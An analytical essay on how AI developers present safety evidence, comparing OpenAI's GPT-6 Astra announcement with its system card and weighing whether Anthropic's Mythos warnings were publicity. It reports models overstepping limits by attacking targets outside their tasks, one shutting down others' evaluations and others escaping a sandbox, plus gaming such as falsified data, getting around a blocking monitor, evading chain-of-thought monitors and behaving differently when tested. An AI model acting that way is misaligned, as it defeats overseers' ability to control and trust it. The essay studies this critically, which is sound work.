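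Ren and colleagues gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score by combining its results on 12 benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. The benchmarks were weighted so that the models' scores differed as much as possible. This combination, the first principal component, accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they have no relationship, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

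| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Bias when the facts do not settle the answer | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harm and power-seeking in text-based games | −49.9% |
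| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The average correlation between two ordinary capability benchmarks was 67.5%, so by this measure TruthfulQA is as much a capability benchmark as they are. The bias tests measured something different. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, so a developer whose new model was more capable and also scored better on sycophancy would have better grounds for claiming progress on safety.

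The choice of metric can make a more capable model look better calibrated. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and lower is better. A model that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores much better because it is right more often. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between Brier scores and accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration error.

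The BBQ bias test includes control questions whose answers are clear from the text, which mostly test reading comprehension. Google DeepMind had presented results on these questions as a safety metric, although the results had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

Greater capability can make people safer. For example, a model that makes fewer medical errors is less likely to harm a patient. But the improvement is misleading if the developer attributes it to safety work, or if readers take it as reassurance about deliberate misuse, which greater capability can make worse.

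The study is also a limited guide to current system cards because its models date from 2024 or earlier, and a correlation across models from many developers does not explain why one particular model improved. Ren and colleagues recommend that creators of safety benchmarks report each benchmark's correlation with capability. A developer could also compare versions of the same model before and after safety training, as OpenAI did for much of its GPT-4 card.

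### Which omissions developers can justify

Developers have some good reasons to summarise their safety results. Details of a weapons test could help someone build a weapon, and details of elicitation methods could help attackers or competitors. If a developer publishes its test questions, later models may learn the answers in training, which would make the test useless. Long technical sections also put off non-experts, whom Meta wanted to reach with its early cards.

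Developers have nevertheless promised to publish a good deal. McCaslin and colleagues quote OpenAI's commitment to publish "our reasoning for the deployment decision" and Anthropic's to release key information about its evaluations, except for sensitive details. Each reason for summarising accounts for only some of the omissions.

| Omission | Best reason for it | What the developer could still publish |
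|---|---|---|
| Questions from a weapons test | They may be hazardous, or later models may train on them | One example with the dangerous parts removed |
| Prompts and tools used in elicitation | They may help attackers or competitors | The number of attempts and a general description |
| Number of questions and margin of error | They make the main text harder to read | Figures in an appendix |
| Human baseline | No suitable experts may have taken the test | Existing expert scores, or an explanation of why there are none |
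| Results that would have changed the decision | The decision depends on judgement | An indicative set of results that would cause concern |

OpenAI showed that redaction can work when it published partly redacted questions from a 2024 study of biological threats. For details too dangerous to publish at all, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the card, which earns credit under STREAM. Several developers already share details with such institutes in confidence, but ordinary readers benefit only if the institute says publicly what it checked.

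A short summary can keep a report readable, so readability is a poor reason to leave out an appendix. Samadi argues that longer reports can be hard to use, and that readers mainly need a clear way to get from the summary to the evidence.

Lack of time is a more plausible excuse for some gaps than for others. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers write these reports on aggressive commercial schedules, and they offer a three-page template to reduce the work. Running a new study with human experts before a launch could take weeks. Copying the number of questions or an existing expert score from a benchmark's original paper takes minutes, so lack of time is unlikely to explain why a report omits them. Reed and colleagues suggest that some missing items had not seemed important to developers at the time. Companies also rarely publish enough to reproduce their capability results, which supports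 this more innocent explanation.

Leaving out the results that would have changed a decision is harder to excuse on these grounds, because describing them takes little space and need not reveal anything dangerous. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may prefer to weigh all the evidence together, so they ask only for an indicative, non-binding set of results. Publishing even that carries a commercial risk, since a developer whose model exceeds the stated level will have to defend the launch to anyone who read the earlier document. Anthropic accepted this risk when it published the rule-out limit that Opus 4.6 exceeded.

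## What launches put first and when the risk documents appear

Even a thoroughly documented safety result has little influence on people who have already made up their minds about the model. The order of the launch material and the timing of each document determine what people see first. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, for example, it published an announcement, a safety overview and a system card the same day, almost four weeks after it first warned the public about the model.

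### How the Astra announcement begins

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduces "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" in its first sentence, presenting safety as a selling point from the start. The next paragraph reports scores of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath (research mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzle games), and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI therefore listed a dangerous capability among Astra's main achievements.

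OpenAI returns to alignment after the release schedule and a quotation from the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3. One of its tests gave models a very hard or impossible hacking task, with another system within reach that they had no permission to attack. Astra never went beyond its authorised target, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards.

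Four sections follow on computer use, professional work, coding and science. After them, about halfway through the text, OpenAI first mentions that Astra has reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, which is its safety framework. The least welcome finding, that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, gets four sentences about four-fifths of the way through.

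The capability tables at the end include several comparisons that Astra lost. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, Astra scored 61.2, behind three Claude models, the best of which scored 65.7. That result is hard to reconcile with the description "most intelligent". By contrast, all six rows of the alignment table make Astra look good, and none measures monitorability.

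One possible reason is that outsiders publish the Intelligence Index, so readers would notice if OpenAI left it out. The monitorability figures, by contrast, come from OpenAI's own tests. Grossman described the same difference between a diamond's weight and a doctor's claim to be the best in the world.

### One benchmark with two scores

OpenAI claims in the announcement that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning it scores so close to the maximum that the benchmark can hardly measure further improvement. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games without instructions, so a model has to explore each one, work out the goal and plan how to reach it.

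ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, from different harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test). The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model, and it let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, using features OpenAI had designed for this purpose.

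The two scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. Astra scored 62.7% at the maximum setting and 99.9% at a lower one. At that lower setting, it scored 54.8% with the Standard harness, so changing the harness alone raised its score by 45 percentage points.

OpenAI's figure is accurate. The company says in a footnote that it used its own harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance", and that these changes do not specifically target the benchmark. The footnote does not mention the score of 62.7%.

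A good argument for OpenAI's choice is that customers can use the same features. The higher score also cost less to produce, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The comparison with a rival is harder to defend, because OpenAI's table puts Astra's 99.9% next to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, but the footnote about the harness covers only Astra. ARC Prize presents its policy of reporting both kinds of result as new, so the Claude score probably comes from the Standard harness. Astra still scored about twice as high as Opus 5 on that harness, which would have been an impressive claim on its own.

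ARC Prize called both scores state of the art and described Astra as a step change. But it said it was not claiming that the model was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI quoted the praise near the top of its announcement and left out the caution about AGI. OpenAI did not claim there that Astra was AGI, but its president, Greg Brockman, came close to doing so when speaking to reporters.

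### A better aligned model that is harder to monitor

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, can reveal that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Monitorability is how reliably a person or another AI model can detect misbehaviour from the chain of thought, the model's actions or both.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) puts the Critical cyber rating in its opening paragraph. The third and fifth of its seven points make claims about alignment and monitorability. These claims are compatible, because a model can misbehave less often and also leave fewer clues when it does.

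However, some of the evidence for better behaviour depends on monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to earlier models. An automated monitor, which judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. The safety overview reports this as roughly half as many flags for Astra.

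If the monitor missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, this result overstates the improvement. Suppose each model seriously misbehaved 100 times. A monitor that caught 73% of Sol's cases and 34% of Astra's would produce these numbers, even though Astra behaved no better. A drop in detection that large is probably unrealistic, but a smaller one would still exaggerate the improvement.

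Other tests avoid this weakness because they check what the model did. In one, a second model blocked a command it classified as unsafe. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. This result and the forbidden-target test are fairly good evidence that Astra follows restrictions more often than Sol in situations like these.

#### A narrower account of the problem

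The announcement describes the decline in monitorability more narrowly than the card does. According to the announcement, the finding is based on tests in which Astra was explicitly asked to evade monitoring.

The card does report such tests. In one, OpenAI gave models instructions about their chain of thought, for example to avoid certain words or to appear to think about something else. When the chain of thought was around 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra, when prompted to commit sabotage, could sometimes do so without triggering the highest alert level.

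But the card also reports a decline in monitorability in tests where nobody asked the model to hide anything. Astra tended to write shorter chains of thought that left out the evidence a monitor needed. OpenAI has revised the card since launch, but The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quoted part of this finding on the day of the rollout, so the original card included it.

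A reader of the announcement could reasonably conclude that Astra becomes harder to monitor only when someone tells it to hide its reasoning. The safety overview is worded more carefully, describing the findings as "largely" based on tests that give the model this instruction. The announcement, which probably has the most readers, omits that qualifier.

The card has some reassuring findings that the announcement could also have used. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol, and much of the gap in chain-of-thought monitoring closed when Astra wrote more. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent text. It also said that it would not accept further deterioration beyond a limit, which it did not specify, without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

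#### What outside testers found

The announcement links to the system card three times but leaves out two sets of findings from outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute ran simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and an internet connection seemed to have been left open by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, Astra tried to attack targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to insert malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions explicitly prohibited using the internet, it did so in two of 500 runs.

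This result is hard to reconcile with the perfect restraint that the announcement's 0% might suggest, since both tests combine a difficult hacking task with a tempting target outside the task. But the institute cautioned that Astra often considered, correctly, that it might be in a simulation, and that it was unclear how much this affected its actions. The card gives no figure for Astra's predecessor, Sol, on this test, so readers cannot tell whether Astra did better or worse.

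Apollo Research had three days for its tests, and its results were more flattering but less conclusive. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. In about half of all samples at the highest setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo therefore did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment. OpenAI left Apollo out, omitting both the favourable comparison with Sol and this warning.

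| Finding about Astra | Announcement | Safety overview | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical level of cyber capability | About halfway through | Opening paragraph | Opening paragraph |
| Harder to monitor when told to evade monitors | Near the end | Fifth of seven points | Yes, with test results |
| Harder to monitor without such instructions | No | Implied | Yes, with test results |
| Attacks on outside targets in the UK institute's simulations | No | No | Yes |
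| Apollo's doubts about what good behaviour proves | No | No | Yes |

The announcement had room for two customers' praise of Astra's coding and legal work but included none of the outside alignment results. An announcement has to leave out almost everything in a card this long, but space alone cannot explain that omission.

### The warnings before the launch

OpenAI did not save all its bad news for launch day. The main dates are:

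- **2 August:** OpenAI publishes proofs of ten long-standing mathematical problems that Astra had solved, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026).
- **7 August:** In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company warns that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability. It pauses internal work on Astra that does not meet stricter security rules.
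- **18 August:** OpenAI reports that a significant number of Astra workloads remain paused.
- **1 September:** OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the model meets the Critical threshold and explains why the company has delayed parts of its development and release.
- **3 September:** OpenAI begins the rollout, starting with a limited set of organisations, and publishes the announcement, safety overview and system card.
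- **9 September:** OpenAI expands the card's discussion of the limits of its alignment tests.

The first publicity about Astra was about capability, but a major risk disclosure came 27 days before the launch. OpenAI says it reached its conclusion about cyber risk the night before it published the warning, which would have left little time to plan the release around sales. The warning also had drawbacks for OpenAI, which slowed its own work and told customers to expect safety checks that would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks.

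This early disclosure is good evidence that OpenAI does not always delay risk reporting until a launch can overshadow it. OpenAI was also under other pressure to disclose early. In July, OpenAI models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI would have found it hard to keep quiet a few weeks later about a model that was even better at hacking.

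In its post of 1 September, OpenAI promised to "be transparent about what risks remain" and listed additional monitoring of Astra's chain of thought as a safeguard, but did not mention that the chain of thought had become less informative. Gizmodo called the description of this monitoring vague and contrasted it with the card's report of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. OpenAI had probably begun investigating the decrease when it published the post, given how much of the card the investigation fills, though it may not have had final results.

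The documents also give different values for a number that OpenAI used to promote Astra. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 56% of tests according to the post, 55.4% at the highest reasoning setting according to the card, and 48% according to the announcement. The announcement's figure makes Astra's improvement look smaller, so different test conditions are a more likely explanation than salesmanship.

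A card can appear on time and still be incomplete. According to OpenAI's change log, the 9 September edits expanded on the point that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The version available for the first six days was less cautious.

### What reporters chose for the first day

Axios and Semafor both put capability first in their first-day coverage, though neither simply copied the announcement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) led with Brockman's remark, which he had made at the end of a press briefing. It explained the Critical threshold in the middle and covered the decline in monitorability at the end, with a comment from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) began with OpenAI's claims to have surpassed Anthropic and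 approached AGI, then turned to the Critical threshold.

Horne's (2026) article for the consumer technology site Android Authority, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, has a three-point summary. The second point mentions the Critical rating in the same sentence as the model's improved resistance to misuse. A story by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, opens with the rollout and OpenAI's promise of safeguards. It also quotes Pachocki on the danger that a capable model might act against its user's intentions.

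Two outlets focused on monitoring. The Stack put the drop in monitorability in its headline. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same parts of the model repeatedly. They mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further until no human could follow a model's reasoning. In the card, OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes did not cause the increase in Astra's control over its chain of thought.

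Three of these six stories led with capability, two led with monitoring, and AFP's led with both the release and its safeguards. All six covered some risk. Six stories are too few to represent the press, but they show that reporters could find the risk material on launch day and sometimes thought it was the main story.

The Critical rating was reported more widely than the monitorability finding. Reporters had known about the rating for two days, and had known it was possible for almost four weeks. Fortune (2026), for example, had explained the threshold on 1 September. Early disclosure may have helped, but the subject may have helped too, because monitorability takes longer to explain than "can hack well-protected systems".

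#### A headline from outside the documents

The Next Web (2026) judged on 4 September that the AGI claim had taken most of the attention. The claim came from a spoken briefing and was not in the announcement, the overview or the system card. Counting pages in the launch package would therefore not have detected it, and a better organised system card would not have drawn attention away from it.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* argued that readers should consider the capability and safety halves of the announcement together. It also pointed out that Brockman was an interested party, speaking while OpenAI was planning to sell shares to the public. He may sincerely believe the claim, as the article allows, but it still helped to sell the company.

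Other outlets repeated OpenAI's wording more directly. NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT-6 Astra* and Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* both put the alignment claim in their headlines. NDTV Profit listed the 99.9% score among Astra's strong results, while Engadget explained that different setups can produce different scores. Willison gave both of ARC Prize's scores, so readers who read slightly past the headlines could find the comparison OpenAI had left out.

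### Cards that came late or never

Several well-known models launched in 2025 without a card. A simple way to measure the delay is to count the days from when the public could first use a model to when its first card appeared.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the model card on 16 April. In the meantime, Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. When the card appeared, experts complained to TechCrunch that it was sparse, with no mention of Google's safety framework.

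OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and never gave it a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and would not get one. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and dated the model's card 20 August. In July, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but it had not yet published the results.

A more recent contrast is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, whose release the technology site 9to5Mac reported on 1 September 2026. OpenAI cites the model's 212-page system card in footnotes to the Astra announcement, so the card probably appeared no more than two days later.

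| Model | Public release | First card | Lag | Main subjects of first-day coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | TechCrunch: reasoning and benchmark scores |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | No card | TechCrunch: coding performance |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | TechCrunch: benchmark claims, a $300 monthly subscription and earlier antisemitic posts by Grok |
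| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | By 3 September 2026 | At most 2 days | 9to5Mac: an upgrade to Claude |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | None | Axios and Semafor: AGI and the Critical cyber rating |

Reporters covering the first three launches had no card to use. The Grok 4 coverage shows that they can still report risk without one if a model has already misbehaved in public, but outsiders may have no way of learning about a model's worst test results except from a card.

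The table does not show that developers in general are publishing faster. It contains five launches, chosen partly because they contrast, and the two from 2026 come from developers that had often published cards at launch before. xAI, at least, now publishes more than it did for Grok 4.

A short lag also doesn't show that a card is good. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's and doubted that its tests would have detected new alignment problems. OpenAI's card for Astra, a few models later, was its longest in Campsie and colleagues' collection. Recording a single date for each model can also miss documents released later. Anthropic, for example, published its sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 at least four days after the model's card.

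### Why a risk document might be late or unread

The time between a model's launch and the release of its system card is not good evidence that the developer is trying to steer attention, because both a long delay and no delay can serve that purpose. If customers and journalists have moved on by the time the card appears, an awkward finding will do less damage, much as investors may react more slowly to earnings announced on a Friday. Publishing the card with the announcement can have a similar effect, because the two then compete for the same busy readers.

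A simpler explanation is that the work was unfinished. This fits Google's description of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental, since a developer may still be changing such a model and may not want to document a version it will soon replace. However, paying subscribers could use the model from the first day, so they faced any risks it had regardless of what Google called the release. Google also said it had already done safety testing. The model's experimental status could explain an incomplete report, but it is a weak justification for publishing nothing.

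The same goes for xAI. If Hendrycks was right that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, missing tests cannot account for the whole delay, but staff might still have needed several weeks to check the results and write them up. As in the example of a launch team with 100 hours, an employer that puts launch material first can leave the card unfinished without anyone deciding to conceal it. Launch work would still have crowded out the card in that case.

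OpenAI said it did not publish a system card for GPT-4.1 because the model was not at the frontier, which amounts to a judgement that it added little new risk. When the company brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May 2025, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, argued that the model did not introduce new ways of interacting with users and was not more intelligent than o3, which already had a system card.

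This argument is reasonable for dangerous capabilities, because if o3 could not give an attacker much help with some task, a weaker model probably could not either. It works less well for behaviour, because a less capable model can still be easier to misuse or more likely to mislead its users. In April 2025, the AI researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often than the older GPT-4o after both had received extra training on insecure code. His result shows that a model can behave worse than an older one in ways a capability ranking would not reveal, though it does not show that ordinary GPT-4.1 was unsafe, because he tested modified models.

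Even if OpenAI was right about GPT-4.1, it could have published a page at launch that named the closest model with a system card, listed the tests it had repeated and gave the results. The page would have taken very little work, and a developer that believes a model adds no new risk has the least to lose by publishing its evidence. Readers could then have checked OpenAI's judgement.

Dates alone can't show which of these explanations is right. The 22-day wait for Google's card could mean that the document was finished and awaiting approval, that a team was working late every night to complete it, or that the company did not consider it urgent. A pattern over many launches would be more informative, but still ambiguous. If a developer's reassuring cards always appeared on launch day and its worrying ones a month later, steering would look plausible, but worrying results also take longer to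 investigate and explain.

Internal records would help much more, especially the dates when a developer finished each test, completed a first draft and approved the card. Developers could publish these dates in the card without revealing anything hazardous. If a developer held back a finished draft until the launch publicity faded, that would be strong evidence of steering. Tests that ended the day before publication would support the more innocent explanation.

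## When reports of danger work as publicity

A developer has a reason to bury a risk finding only if it is bad for business. Some critics think such findings are often good for business, because a model that can break into well-protected computers must be very capable. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, many of the AI industry's most vocal critics would agree with the investor David Sacks that warnings about AI are self-serving because they make the companies behind them seem more valuable and powerful.

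Capability benchmarks fill only about a fifth of Anthropic's recent cards. If warnings also advertise, the promotional share is much larger.

### From GPT-2 to "scare, hype, release"

An early example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce deceptive text, so it released a small version first, larger ones over the following months and the full model in November. Digital Citizen's *What Is Anthropic's Claude Mythos* says many people criticised this staged release as overcautious at the time. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but thinks the concern was reasonable, because OpenAI did not know what would happen once anyone could generate text on demand.

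In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who went on to Anthropic, helped write OpenAI's post on GPT-2. He accuses them of repeating the same routine for seven years: "scare, hype (evoking media interest), and (eventually) release."

But a cautious developer would also warn people, hold the model back and release it once it had safeguards. To distinguish caution from publicity, readers need to know whether the danger was real and whether the developer used the delay to reduce it. The evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous is weak. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a better test case because outsiders have examined it closely.

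### The model Anthropic held back

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and published a 244-page system card for it, but said it would not make the model generally available. The main reason was that Mythos could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model without making it generally available.

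Anthropic withheld the model but gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 further organisations. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The withheld model already had some of the world's largest companies as users and a set price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

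In the launch post, Anthropic warned that the fallout "could be severe" for economies, public safety and national security if such capabilities spread. But in the system card, it concluded that catastrophic risks remain low, and it explained in a footnote on page 13 that its safety framework did not require it to withhold the model. Anthropic was therefore more cautious than its rules required, but it had published no rule for this decision, so readers had no standard to check it against.

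Most of the coverage took its tone from the launch post. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* described a mostly unsettling moment in AI development. In the New York Times, Thomas Friedman worried about children accidentally blowing up the power grid. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* was more sceptical, reporting that cybersecurity experts thought the capabilities mattered but did not all believe the most alarming claims.

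### The accusation of a publicity stunt

OpenAI's Sam Altman called the Claude Mythos launch "clearly incredible marketing". According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared it to telling people that you have built a bomb and will sell them a shelter for $100 million. That figure matches the value of the credits Anthropic was giving away. Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, and four months later OpenAI was warning about GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities.

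Critics with less at stake made more specific objections. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus complained that Anthropic had tested the model's attacks with sandboxing turned off. A browser's sandbox stops a malicious web page from reaching the rest of the computer, so the test was much easier than a real attack. He is right, but Anthropic had disclosed this in the card. It also disclosed that almost every successful attack on Firefox relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed.

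Planet Earth and Beyond's *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is* reports other objections. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, dismissed the claims as "BS from self-delusion". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic had used vague language and left out the metrics needed to verify its claims. The article also finds the timing suspicious. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public, and in the previous month customers had complained about its coding product and the product's source code had leaked. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos since 24 February, so the company did not invent the model to distract from those problems, though it may have timed the announcement to its advantage.

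Om Malik (2026), in *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man*, objects to the name Mythos. In ancient Greek, a mythos was a story that a community accepted without checking, and Malik thinks Anthropic was inviting the public to accept its claims the same way.

The main argument in Anthropic's defence is that holding back a model is expensive. *Against Credulous AI Hype* quotes Wiblin's view that Mythos would probably have pushed Anthropic's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The essay objects that he does not explain this estimate, and that Anthropic might have been building excitement for an unfinished product. Dozens of organisations were able to use Mythos, so it is hard to argue that it was simply unfinished. But Anthropic may not have had the computing power to serve everyone. Planet Earth and Beyond cites a memo in which OpenAI said that Anthropic was short of it. A rival's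 memo is weak evidence, but if it was right, Anthropic gave up much less revenue than Wiblin supposed.

Zvi believed Anthropic's claim about the model's capabilities because a false claim would quickly have backfired. This is a sensible use of the disclosure theory described earlier. The public could not check the claim, but Apple and Google could run the model on their own code and would have had little reason to keep helping if it found nothing.

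### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos on a simulated attack called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete the attack and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

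AISI later received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for this checkpoint and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, including results on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves an industrial control system.

| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Average steps completed (of 32) | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
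| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | No |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 | No |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not stated | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | About 22 | No |

Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos had been equally good, a gap at least as large as 3 versus 6 would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved.

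AISI told the models to attack simulated networks and gave them access. The networks had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. That is a serious capability, but far less than a model would need to let children blow up the power grid.

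#### The comparison with GPT-5.5

The sceptics' best evidence is probably GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the two models performed about equally well in AISI's simulation, and OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 did not cause a catastrophe.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by an independent research organisation, offers two explanations for the apparent tie. Some tests used the early version of Mythos, which really was close to GPT-5.5, and several other benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models. Epoch AI also combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, the version of Mythos given to Anthropic's partners was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).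 Epoch AI considers Mythos much better at developing attacks, but the intervals overlap, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport looked at a single benchmark and saw solid incremental progress. Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, so the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. Epoch AI suspects that models have essentially reached the ceiling on this benchmark, in which case it could not have shown a much larger gain.

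#### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI distinguishes between finding a flaw in software and turning a known flaw into a working attack, two skills that the launch publicity conflated. It found clear evidence of a big improvement in the second skill.

The evidence on Mythos's ability to find flaws is mixed. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for extensive searches during those months, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

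The accusation of a stunt is therefore wrong on the main point, because Mythos could do much of what Anthropic claimed. The critics were right that its advantage in finding flaws was unproven and that the most frightening scenarios went beyond the evidence. The increase in recorded vulnerabilities suggests that defenders used the delay, which is harder to show for GPT-2.

### Why a warning can be both true and profitable

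Anthropic says Mythos is good at cybersecurity because it is good at coding generally. A model that can analyse complicated software well enough to break it can also repair it, or write new software for a paying customer. A bank that reads about the attacks can reasonably conclude that it needs better defences and that it wants to use the model, so Anthropic can benefit without exaggerating.

A developer's sales motive is a reason to doubt a warning, but usually not to reject it. Suppose 100 developers each have a new model, and 20 of the models are dangerous. All 20 of those developers announce the danger, and 20 of the other 80 exaggerate and announce one too. Half of the 40 announcements are true, so a reader who either believed or dismissed them all would be wrong half the time. If an outside tester confirms 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, it confirms 18 true claims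 and two false ones. A confirmed claim then has a 90% chance of being true, even though the developers had a motive to exaggerate.

The motive could still affect which dangers a developer chooses to describe, because a model that breaks into a web browser sounds powerful, but a developer sounds careless if it admits missing its own model's misbehaviour. Anthropic's card for Mythos contains both kinds of finding, and the second kind is hard to explain as advertising. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before allowing wide internal use, but the review missed the most worrying behaviour. Anthropic also admits that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it gave them to staff. When asked to stop a single evaluation, one of those versions shut down similar ones belonging to other people, despite a warning to be careful.

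The card also promotes the model in a more ordinary way, by praising its behaviour. Anthropic describes Mythos as its best-aligned model by a significant margin, but says it probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. It explains this by comparing the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Zvi quotes, objected that Anthropic could truthfully claim only that the model had set new high scores on its alignment tests, because a capable model can work out what its examiners want to see.

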